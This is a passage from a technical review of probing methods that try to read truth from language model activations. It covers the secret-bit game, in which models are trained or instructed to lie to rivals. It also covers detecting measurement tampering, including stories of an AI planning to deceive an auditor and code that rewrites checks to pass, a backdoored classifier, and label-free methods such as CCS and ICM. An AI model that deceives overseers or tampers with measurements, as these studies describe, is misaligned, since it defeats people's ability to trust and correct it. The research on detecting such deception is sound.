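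Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two candidate labels "perfect aliasing." Training on more honest prompts does not remove it, and neither does testing the probe on held-out honest prompts, because the labels agree there too. The two interpretations make different predictions only where the expected answer is false.

A truth probe that had learned the expected answer would score below chance on a model that deceives, even if the truth were still easy to read from the activations. This weakens the common inference that a below-chance score means the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Jayabahu cites two such scores from 2026, 0.376 from Taufeeque and colleagues and 0.374 from Natarajan and colleagues, without claiming that aliasing caused either. The argument does not imply that the activations contain separate directions for the truth and the expected answer,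 or that a probe will follow the expected answer when it differs from the truth. In the transfer from Alice to Bob, probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth.

### Two scores that add up to one

On yes/no trials where the expected answer is false, a single probe has two AUROCs, one for predicting the truth and one for predicting the expected answer. Jayabahu shows that they always sum to 1. To see why, take every pair of trials in which the correct answer is yes for one and no for the other. Let *N* be the number of pairs and *W* the number in which the probe gives the "yes" trial the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Then

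AUROC_truth = *W* / *N*

Now score the same probe against the expected answers. Every yes becomes a no and every no a yes, so the pairs stay the same but the other trial in each pair should now come out on top. The probe ranks *N* − *W* pairs correctly, and

AUROC_expected = (*N* − *W*) / *N* = 1 − AUROC_truth

Four trials are enough to check this:

| Trial | Correct answer | Expected answer | Probe's score |
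|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | 0.8 |
| B | Yes | No | 0.3 |
| C | No | Yes | 0.6 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.9 |

A truth probe should score A and B above C and D. This probe does so in only one of the four pairs, A and C, so its AUROC as a truth probe is 0.25. An expected-answer probe should score C and D above A and B. This probe does so in the other three pairs, so its AUROC as an expected-answer probe is 0.75.

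The identity follows from the labels alone, so it is not a discovery about language models. Jayabahu checked it on 751 combinations of model setup and layer and found only rounding errors, which confirms that the software works. The identity holds only when the expected answer is the opposite of the truth on every trial. In the quirky models, for instance, it applies only to questions where Alice and Bob disagree.

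### The secret-bit game

Jayabahu tested the argument with a game in which a model should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. The system prompt, a text that sets up the conversation, contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the flag's value. In the main version, the user also supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model answers with one letter. If the flag is 1, the model should answer K to an ally and L to a rival.

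The letters and their meanings change randomly from trial to trial, so a probe cannot find the bit just by detecting which letter comes next. If the model answered with the digit itself, the next symbol would be a third label that agreed with the truth on every ally trial.

Some of the models learned the game by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. A truthful answer to an ally earned 1 point and a false one lost 1. A false answer to a rival earned 1.5 points and a truthful one lost 2. Other models had no such training, only an instruction in the system prompt to deceive rivals.

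Jayabahu trained logistic regression probes to predict the secret bit from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. One probe was trained on ally trials only, and the other on trials from both roles. The scores below are AUROCs for the true bit at the final layer, on about 150 held-out rival trials per run.

| Model | Why it deceives | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both roles |
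|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (three runs) | Reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward, larger training steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reward, revised points | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward, original settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
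| Mistral-7B | Reward, original settings | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the reward-trained Gemma, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 on the rival trials, ranking them almost perfectly in reverse. By the identity, its score as an expected-answer probe was 0.994. The probe trained on both roles read the bit perfectly from the same activations, from layer 4 to the final layer, 42. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might have concluded that reward training had taught the model to hide the bit.

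The second probe had to fit both ally and rival trials, so it is not just the first probe with its sign reversed, which would get the rival trials right and the ally trials wrong. At the final layer, the cosine between the two directions was 0.53 in Gemma, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one. The second probe also cannot rely on a weighted sum of the expected answer and the user's role, because no such sum can reproduce the true bit, which equals the expected answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival.

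The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The probe trained on both roles had 700 training examples, about twice as many as the other, and those examples included rival trials with correct labels. Jayabahu did not run a version with equal amounts of training data. The result does show that the bit was still in the activations. But the probe trained on both roles, like the one trained with correct labels under Bob, needs labels that a user would rarely have.

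### Models whose probes did not reverse

In the last two rows of the table, the ally-trained probe stayed well above chance. These models gave every rival the same answer, 1 for Llama and 0 for Mistral, which was wrong on about half the trials and so looks like deception half the time. Both still answered allies truthfully. With larger training steps and batches, the same base Llama model learned to lie consistently, and its ally-trained probe fell to 0.056. A model that gives rivals a fixed answer may not compute the opposite of the bit, which would leave no reversed signal in its late layers for the probe to pick up, but the experiment does not test this directly.

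A model's rate of lying does not by itself predict whether its probe will reverse. A Mistral model under instruction lied on every rival trial in the version without codes, and its ally-trained probe still scored 0.970. But that model told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so it had not learned to treat the two roles properly. Among the models that told allies the truth on at least 98% of trials and lied to rivals on at least 99%, no ally-trained probe scored above 0.056 at the final layer. The instructed Gemma's probe also reversed, although that model lied less often.

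The original scoring may have made the game harder to learn. A model that lied to everyone lost 1 point with allies and gained 1.5 with rivals, an average gain of 0.25 per trial. With revised scoring that penalized constant lying, Qwen2.5-14B learned to distinguish allies from rivals.

An apparent internal difference between rewarded and instructed deception may have come from how well the models played rather than from how they learned to deceive. In the game without codes, the ally-trained probe scored 0.000 on the reward-trained Llama and at least 0.985 on the instructed one. But the instructed Llama also played less reliably, lying to only 73.5% of rivals. Jayabahu then compared eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models in which both members played perfectly, and every probe scored 0.000.

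### Frozen and refitted probes

Aliasing also complicates comparisons between prompts or between versions of a model, because the result can depend on whether a researcher refits the probe for each condition or trains it once and applies it frozen to the rest. Jayabahu tried both on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals and leaving the model's weights unchanged. Probes refitted on ally trials under each of 14 wordings scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials under the same wording. A probe trained under the remaining wording and then frozen scored at least 0.875 on rival trials under all 14.

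The gap was largest when the instruction was to lie to every rival without exception. On the same rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. Two probes that perform equally well on honest answers can therefore rank dishonest answers in almost opposite orders. A reader who saw only the refitted probe's scores might conclude that the stronger wording had reversed the model's representation of the truth.

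The wording did alter the activations. From layer 16 onwards, they differed more between wordings on rival trials than on ally trials. But a change in a refitted probe's score reflects the change in the probe as well as any change in the activations, and only a frozen probe can isolate the effect of the activations. Jayabahu cites related evidence from Natarajan and colleagues, who attribute 70.6% of the variance in their probes' scores to the choice of training prompts.

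### When the model has to work out the bit

In all the experiments so far, the prompt states the bit, so a probe could succeed by reading a copy of the digit that the model had carried forward. Jayabahu therefore designed a version in which the model has to infer the bit. In one example, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the overflow bit is 1 if P holds fewer items than Q, so the bit is 0. In other trials the numbers change places or the rule uses "more" instead of "fewer". The bit depends on the combination of the larger queue's position and the rule's direction, and no weighted sum of the two can give it.

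In an instructed Gemma model, the probe trained on both roles was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. Other probes could already read both ingredients perfectly at layers 8 and 16. This timing suggests that the model combined the ingredients between layers 16 and 24, and it counts against the probe reading a copied digit. A probe trained on two of the four question templates also scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onwards.

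However, this version did not reproduce the main result. The model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered correctly on 73.3% of ally trials, and the ally-trained probe's score never fell below 0.374. Three attempts to teach the inferred game by reward failed. There is therefore no example yet of a model that reliably lies about something it had to work out and whose ally-trained probe reverses.

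The inferred game also shows that freezing a probe does not guarantee a sound measurement. Jayabahu trained a probe on both roles in the stated-bit game and applied it unchanged to the reward-trained Gemma in the inferred game. Its score dropped as low as 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. The direction that encoded the stated bit well was evidently not a general direction for truth.

### Whether the bit affects the answer

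A probe can read a bit that the model doesn't believe or use, so Jayabahu looked for evidence of use by steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the residual stream while the model runs. In the reward-trained Gemma, the direction from both roles had almost no effect. Even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation vector, at most 2 in 1,000 answers to rivals were truthful.

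Steering had more effect on the instructed Gemma. On rival trials where the bit was 1, steering at layer 32 along the same direction moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52%. The direction from ally trials moved it between 16% and 93%, so the probe that read the truth better had less influence on the answer. Where the bit was 0, the direction from both roles never produced a truthful answer. In the reward-trained Qwen, that direction raised the truthful share from zero to 57% on trials where the bit was 1, but only when the added vector was more than twice the typical length.

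Even the larger effects are hard to interpret. Jayabahu added the same vector on every trial, so the model may have become more likely to answer 1 regardless of what it represented as true. Removing the direction did not change behaviour, but a new probe could still read the bit afterwards, so this test does not rule out that the model uses the bit.

These results come from a single-author preprint. Jayabahu released the code and summary results, but not the trained models, the probes or the activations. The exact numbers of test trials in each class are missing, so the main scores have no confidence intervals. For two of the steering runs on the inferred bit, it is unclear from the records which Gemma model was steered.

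### Affirmative and negated statements

Aliasing also explains why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated facts. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, trace this to two directions in the activations. They approximate the activation vector *a* of a statement as

*a* ≈ *μ* + *τ* *t*_G + *τp* *t*_P

Here *μ* is the average activation for the statement's topic. The number *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector *t*_G, a general truth direction, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The vector *t*_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

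For these statements, the product *τp* is 1 if the claim would be true without the "not" and −1 if it would be false. For "The city of Bhopal is not in India", *τ* and *p* are both −1, so *τp* is 1. On affirmative statements *p* is always 1, so *τ* and *τp* are identical. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can therefore find the sum *t*_G + *t*_P but cannot separate the two terms.

In negated statements, truth lies along *t*_G − *t*_P instead. If a difference-in-means probe takes *t*_G + *t*_P as its direction, the gap it finds between true and false negated statements is proportional to

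(*t*_G + *t*_P) · (*t*_G − *t*_P) = |*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²

The gap vanishes if the two vectors are equally long. If *t*_P is longer, the probe ranks negated statements in reverse, even though it works well on affirmative ones.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from true and false statements on six topics, with half the statements negated. In LLaMA3-8B, the general direction *t*_G separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements. The AUROC of *t*_P was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. *t*_G also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or", none of which were in the training data. Five other models gave similar results.

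The remedy is the same as in the secret-bit game, but the labels are much easier to get, because anyone who knows whether a sentence is true also knows the label of its negation. Labels can also coincide for reasons other than negation. Levinstein and Herrmann's broader worry, that undisputed truths tend to be widely believed, applies to both affirmative and negated statements.

Bürger and colleagues also tested their new probe, which combines *t*_G with a direction for polarity, on realistic lies. They had LLaMA3-8B play roles in 26 scenarios, each with one version that gave it a reason to lie and one that did not. In one pair, it played an estate agent selling a house with or without hidden termites. The probe correctly classified 93.8% of the 104 clear-cut replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression. But the model mostly lied when it had a reason to and told the truth otherwise,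 so a probe that detected the reason would also have done well. When the model had a reason to lie but replied honestly, the probe was right 82% of the time on average, which is encouraging, but there were only six such replies.

Later work suggests that prompts can also change how activations represent truth. According to Jayabahu, *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) found that context rotates and rescales the truth direction without destroying it. A probe trained in one context could then fail in another even though the activations still contain the information.

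### Outcomes that agree with their measurements

Sometimes nobody can label the cases where the two candidates differ. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, study one such situation, in which people judge an AI system's work through measurements that the system could manipulate. They built four datasets and finetuned language models to predict the measurements. The task is to turn such a model into a detector of the real outcome.

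One dataset puts the SmartVault's diamond into short Python programs. Three checks test whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and an object that prints as "Diamond". In a trusted set of simple programs, the checks are always right. In a larger untrusted set, a program may replace the diamond with a hard rock and rewrite the shininess and name checks, so all three come out positive. In another dataset, the task is to tell whether a piece of code is correct, and the measurements are its test results. For example, if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, a function that should add two numbers passes even if it only doubles the first.

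On the trusted set, "the diamond is there" and "all the checks are positive" always have the same label, so a probe trained on that set could learn either. Training can use the untrusted set's measurements but not its true outcomes, because the set represents cases that people do not understand. This rules out adding labelled counterexamples, which worked for rivals and for negated statements.

The score is the chance that a detector ranks a real positive, where the diamond is present, above a fake one, where the diamond is gone. The sum-to-one identity does not apply here. All the checks are positive in both groups, so a probe that perfectly predicted the checks would score 0.5, not 0.

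A score well below 0.5 therefore needs another explanation. Roger and colleagues found such scores in a dataset of stories about an AI system that has to reach a profit target and sometimes plans to deceive the auditor instead. Probes trained on the trusted stories tended to rank fake successes above real ones. They conclude that some feature separates the two groups in the opposite direction from what the probes learned on the trusted set.

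Some of their techniques use the untrusted set to distinguish between the labels. One of these, probing for evidence of tampering, trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones where the measurements contradict each other. If one check indicates a diamond and another does not, an attempt to tamper may have only partly succeeded. The probe is then applied to examples where every measurement is positive. Another technique first removes the direction along which positive and negative measurements differ on average in the untrusted set, then trains a probe on the trusted set. This is meant to remove the information about the measurements so that the probe has to rely on the outcome.

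The success of these methods varied by dataset. Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best, but it did much worse than a probe trained with the true outcomes, which was almost perfect. Probing for tampering also helped on a third, rather artificial dataset about properties of texts. No technique clearly beat the simple baselines on code correctness. Contradictory measurements are weak evidence of tampering there, since an innocent mistake can also make a function pass some tests and fail others.

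Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the tampering themselves, and no model was trying to avoid detection. They point out that a system trained to satisfy the measurements would have an incentive to avoid contradictory ones, which could leave very few of the examples their most promising technique needs.

The approach also assumes that the trusted set is free of tampering. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a similar assumption on an image classifier with a backdoor, which makes it misclassify images containing a hidden trigger. With a clean trusted set, three versions of its detector had AUROCs of at least 0.968. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger, the AUROCs fell to between 0.878 and 0.931. A few undetected failures in the trusted set may therefore be tolerable, although planted triggers in images are a much simpler problem than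 a system that manipulates its own measurements.

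## Methods that look for truth without labels

Labels can separate the truth from an expected answer only if someone can label the cases where the two differ. If people share a misconception with the model, a probe trained on their labels will learn the misconception, and a test set with the same mistakes won't reveal it. On questions beyond human ability, there may be no correct labels to train on. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, add that nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows.

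Unsupervised methods look for truth without labels by using a property that truth should have. For example, a statement and its negation cannot both be true. In the quirky models, probes based on this property rarely switched to Bob's false answers. In other experiments, the same kinds of probe tracked a character's opinion instead of the truth.

### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known label-free method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. The researcher turns each yes/no question, such as "Is 22+59=237?", into a contrast pair, with one copy answered "Yes" and the other "No", and records an activation vector for each copy.

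The next step, normalization, subtracts the average vector for each ending to remove the effect of the last word. It should preserve the difference between true and false, because "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others, so truth mostly cancels out of the averages.

A linear probe with a sigmoid then gives each copy a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" copy and *p*⁻ for the "No" copy. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

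*L*_consistency = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²

*L*_confidence = min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the confidence term requires one of the two probabilities to be close to 0. The confidence term alone is not enough either, because a probe could satisfy it by assigning every statement a probability near 0.

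Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" copy and 0.2 to the "No" copy. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If both probabilities were 0.5, the total would be 0.25, and if both were 0, it would be 1. To answer the question, CCS averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which gives 0.85 here, and compares the result with 0.5.

Training results depend on the probe's random starting weights, so Burns and colleagues trained it ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS also transferred between tasks, with a probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaging 71.8% on other datasets.

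CCS also stayed accurate when wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy. But Burns and colleagues found that models behaved similarly when the answers at the start were correct, which weakens the result as evidence about systematic errors. The extra text may have confused UnifiedQA without leading it to imitate errors. CCS stayed accurate on activations from the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that processes the question, but its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on those from the decoder, which produces the answer.

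### The unresolved sign

CCS sorts answers into two groups but does not determine which group contains the true answers. If a probe separates the groups well, the same probe with its probabilities reversed also separates them well. Burns and colleagues scored both versions on the test set and reported the higher accuracy.

This choice of sign needs only one bit of information, but it can hide the failure that matters for systematic errors. A probe that always followed a model's false answers would be 0% accurate with one sign and 100% accurate with the other, so it would count as perfect. Mallen and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the sign on Alice's easy questions before testing the probes under Bob.

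Burns and colleagues suggest that conjunctions could show, without labels, which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. One statement from each group is joined to the other with "and". Exactly one of the two is true, so the combined statement is false, and the group in which the probe places it must be the false one. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*. But this reasoning assumes that the probe has separated true statements from false ones.

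Choosing the better sign also makes a probe look more accurate than it is. Mallen et al. cite Fabien Roger's finding that some probes with random weights reach a high AUROC with no training beyond the choice of sign. For this reason, both Mallen et al. and Farquhar et al. included random probes as a baseline. Roger also constructed several different probes that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy, so even a successful search does not identify a unique direction.

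### Principal components

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, contrastive representation clustering (CRC). It subtracts the "No" vector from the "Yes" vector for each question and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most, called the top principal component. The difference points from false to true when the correct answer is yes and the opposite way when it is no, so truth should produce a lot of variation. CRC sorts the questions by which side of zero their differences fall on along this direction, but it again needs outside information to determine which side means yes.

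CRC was right 70.1% of the time, only about one percentage point less than CCS. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Scott Emmons, who concluded from such results that most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and little from its special loss. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agree on individual questions more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Schouten and Bloem (2025) later rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, which can be solved exactly without gradual training, and found similar performance.

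Farquhar and colleagues say that PCA ignores the consistency of truth entirely, but a derivation by EleutherAI shows that this is too strong. Let *A* be the score of the "Yes" copy along some direction and *B* the score of the "No" copy. PCA maximizes the variance of their difference, and

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

The last term increases the variance when one score tends to be high where the other is low, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should be. PCA on contrast pairs therefore favours a form of negation consistency, so its agreement with CCS does not prove that consistency is irrelevant.

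EleutherAI used this result to build VINC-S, a probe whose objective has four adjustable terms. The terms reward high variance, similar scores for paraphrases of a statement, opposite scores for its negation, and separation between labelled true and false examples. The objective includes CRC and difference-in-means as special cases, so the group could measure how much each term helped on the quirky models.

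The gains were small. With prompts in a standard frame and results averaged over all layers, the best settings had a transfer AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for difference-in-means and 0.611 for CRC. These settings included the variance term and left out negation consistency, which had lowered the scores. EleutherAI had expected the opposite because rewarding variance seemed unprincipled. The group called the project's empirical side largely unsuccessful.

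### Any yes/no feature fits the loss

Burns and colleagues justify CCS by arguing that few features of a model's activations, apart from truth, would satisfy its consistency conditions. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the loss itself does nothing to single out truth. Take any feature *h* that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, for example 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. Now imagine a probe whose outputs are

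*p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*

Substituting these into the two terms gives

*L*_consistency = [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0

*L*_confidence = min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0

The second line holds because either *h* or 1 − *h* is always 0. The loss cannot be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss than this one, including a probe for truth. Its answer to each question is ½[*h* + (1 − (1 − *h*))] = *h*, which indicates whether the number of letters is even. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so in practice a probe can only approach zero loss.

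Their second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. From any probe, one can construct another that has the same loss and gives any chosen set of yes/no answers. The construction replaces each probability in a pair with 1 minus its value wherever the original answer differs from the chosen one. In the earlier example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the answer changes from yes to no. The consistency term is still 0.01.

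The confidence term in the original loss does change, from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason for this bias. Their corrected version squares the smallest of *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which is 0.1 both before and after the change. The theorem applies to this version, which they also used in their experiments.

Neither theorem shows that CCS will find an arbitrary feature in practice. A linear probe can only use features that are linearly readable from the activations, and whether the input has an even number of letters probably isn't one of them. But if several features are readable, the loss does not favor truth over the others. Which one the probe learns depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the most prominent one.

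### Random words and other people's opinions

To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added competing features to the prompts. They compared CCS, PCA and k-means clustering on three language models and trained each probe from 50 random starts. The main results come from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues made two copies of each film review, one ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". They then added "Banana" to the end of both copies for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, the level of guessing. PCA and k-means grouped the reviews by the added word, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

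Both copies end with the same word, so a direction that encoded only the word would give them the same score. The probes must have used the combination of word and label, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". Truth in this task also depends on a combination, that of review and label, because a copy is true if its label matches the review. Subtracting the "positive" average from the "positive" copies and the "negative" average from the "negative" copies leaves both the word-label and review-label combinations in the data.

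The effect was weaker in Flan-T5-XXL, which had extra training to follow instructions. On a topic-classification task, PCA and k-means probes on Chinchilla still found the right topics.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated that she thought the review was positive or negative. Her opinion was random. The label-free methods predicted her opinion accurately but failed to classify the review. Reading a different layer of Chinchilla did not help. On Flan-T5-XXL, the prompt had to repeat Alice's view several times before the effect was clear.

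Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than what Alice believed. In that case, the probes would be no better at detecting truth, but the experiment would be weaker evidence that models store characters' beliefs in a form similar to their own beliefs.

A further experiment removed this shortcut. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and in the worked examples Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company. The prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided the word, but it did not include her opinion on the final text. Farquhar and colleagues fixed each probe's sign using the other topics, so that they could detect a reversal on companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies while classifying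 the other texts well. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer on both kinds of text.

They also compared three natural prompts for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy on Chinchilla rose when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally and avoid myths, with or without a professor as the supposed speaker. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge should not depend on such wording. But the instruction may have helped by leading the model to actively evaluate the truth of the text, which Burns and colleagues say is necessary for CCS to work. Even so, a user without labels couldn't tell which prompt worked better.

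Logistic regression trained on correct labels did well in all these experiments, so the activations apparently still contained the answers. But its scores are for the training data and may overstate how well it would do on new questions.

If the competing features are known to fall into groups, a different normalization might remove them. Laurito and colleagues proposed cluster normalization, which sorts the contrast pairs into clusters and then subtracts separate averages within each. If the clusters were "Banana" and "Shed", this would remove the combination of word and label that the probes had used. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried cluster normalization on maths problems where a professor endorsed one of two solutions, but it did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA.

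Farquhar and colleagues doubt another reply, that only a few features behave like truth and so someone could list them all and pick out the model's knowledge. They argue that predicting text from the internet rewards a model for representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Each set of beliefs could satisfy the same consistency conditions, and adding more conditions would not necessarily exclude them.

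### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, take a different approach that does not use a probe. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to a pretrained model, and then uses those labels to finetune or prompt the model. It gives a labelled dataset *D* the score

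*U*(*D*) = *α* Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all other labelled examples) − *I*(*D*)

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each example *xᵢ*, the model is given the other examples with their labels, and the score rises if it then assigns a high probability to the label *yᵢ*. The penalty *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both marked correct. It is needed because giving every example the same label can also make the labels easy to predict. The number *α* sets the balance between mutual predictability and the penalty.

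Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a poor set of labels, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

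The results on standard tasks were much better than those of CCS. The first three rows below are for models finetuned on the labels, and the CCS figures are for the best layer and sign.

| Task | ICM | CCS | Benchmark or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of maths solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| More helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% |
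| Gender of a blog's author | 79.7% | Not reported | 80.5% |

The labels in the last column are correct benchmark labels except on Alpaca, where they come from individual human annotators. Five human annotators averaged only 60% on a sample of the blog task, so ICM drew out an ability that human labels would not have taught. Wen and colleagues could not rule out that the Llama models had seen the public benchmarks in pretraining. They also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with ICM labels for data that was not in its pretraining. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with production-quality human labels.

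Wen and colleagues also built a task that they expected ICM to fail. The model had to judge which of two poems was better, and the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. This preference was arbitrary and the prompt gave no hint of it. ICM did no better than guessing, which shows that it depends on finding a concept that the model already associates with the task. If that concept is a widespread misconception, or the view of a character in the prompt, its labels could also predict one another well.

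### Stress tests from 2026

In a preprint, Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods on datasets with such competing concepts. They also tested easy-to-hard training, which uses correct labels for questions people can check and applies the result to harder ones. They trained their easy-to-hard probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger. Like the probes trained on Alice's easy questions, it learned from easy examples, but it was then applied to a different kind of task.

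The comparison also included bootstrapped few-shot prompting, in which the model labels a set of examples, sees some of them with those labels, labels the set again, and repeats the process. Earlier work had found this method about as accurate as ICM, with much less compute. Most experiments used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which isn't trained to act as an assistant.

| Test | Result for most methods | Exception |
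|---|---|---|
| Maths, with a professor endorsing a random solution | Accuracy fell by over 10 points | |
| Maths, with extra punctuation in a random solution | Accuracy changed by less than 5 points | |
| Maths, with a random solution in another tense | Accuracy changed by less than 2 points | |
| LIAR: is a political statement factually correct? | Answers matched its political leaning better | Ensembles of PCA probes |
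| Civil Comments: is a comment sexually explicit? | Answers matched its toxicity about as well or better | Bootstrapped prompting |
| Malicious commands, after training on 99% or 100% safe ones | AUROC of at most 0.75 | Easy-to-hard probe on Llama 3.1 70B, 0.87 |
| Maths mixed with political value judgements | Relative confidence on maths below 60% | None |

The maths results fit the view that prominence determines which feature a method finds. The professor's opinion interfered most and grammatical tense least. Canavan and colleagues offer the prominence explanation as a hypothesis, since they did not measure prominence independently of the errors.

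The LIAR result is harder to interpret because some of the failures may reflect missing knowledge. A statement's political leaning is usually visible in its wording, but judging its accuracy takes knowledge that a model with 8 billion parameters may lack. Still, the answers tracked political leaning even when the prompt asked about facts, and without labels a user could easily mistake them for judgements of accuracy.

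Unbalanced training data cause a different problem. If every solution in the training set is correct, every "Yes" copy is true and every "No" copy is false. The average "Yes" vector then contains the signal for truth, and normalization subtracts it along with the effect of the word. CCS and PCA got worse on maths in this case. For the same reason, they should also have failed when every training solution was wrong, but they did as well as before or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it.

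An earlier forum post, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, points out that Burns and colleagues trained only on balanced datasets. Balancing a dataset normally requires its labels, so CCS may have depended on them indirectly. Real data can be very unbalanced, as in the test with malicious commands, where nearly all the available examples may be safe. The easy-to-hard probe avoids this imbalance because it never trains on those examples, but it still scored only 0.67 on the smaller Llama model, where CCS reached 0.75 with balanced data.

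The last test checks whether a method is less confident on questions that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Relative confidence is the share of the total variance in the scores that comes from variation among the maths answers, with maths and politics weighted equally. It is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and close to 100% if the political scores stay near the middle. Some methods ranked maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but none exceeded 60% on relative confidence, so a confident score was not evidence that a question had a definite answer. CCS mostly separated the maths from the politics, which is partly a result of mixing two such different datasets.

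Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. First, they trained a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. They hoped the hard questions would supply the prominent features and the easy labels would rule out the irrelevant ones. Second, they combined 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or principal components, in case truth was among the less prominent features. They based the weights on agreement among the probes or on their AUROC on the easy questions.

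On LIAR, every method except ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched political leaning better than factual correctness. But these ensembles did not solve the other problems. On the mixed maths and political data, for instance, a PCA ensemble weighted by the easy questions ranked the maths solutions poorly. No method or combination of methods did well on all the tests.

Even in these results, the methods had some help from correct labels, which a user would not have. Canavan and colleagues used the labels to choose the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified maths problems, and to give each label-free probe the sign with the higher AUROC.

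### Why the quirky models gave a different result

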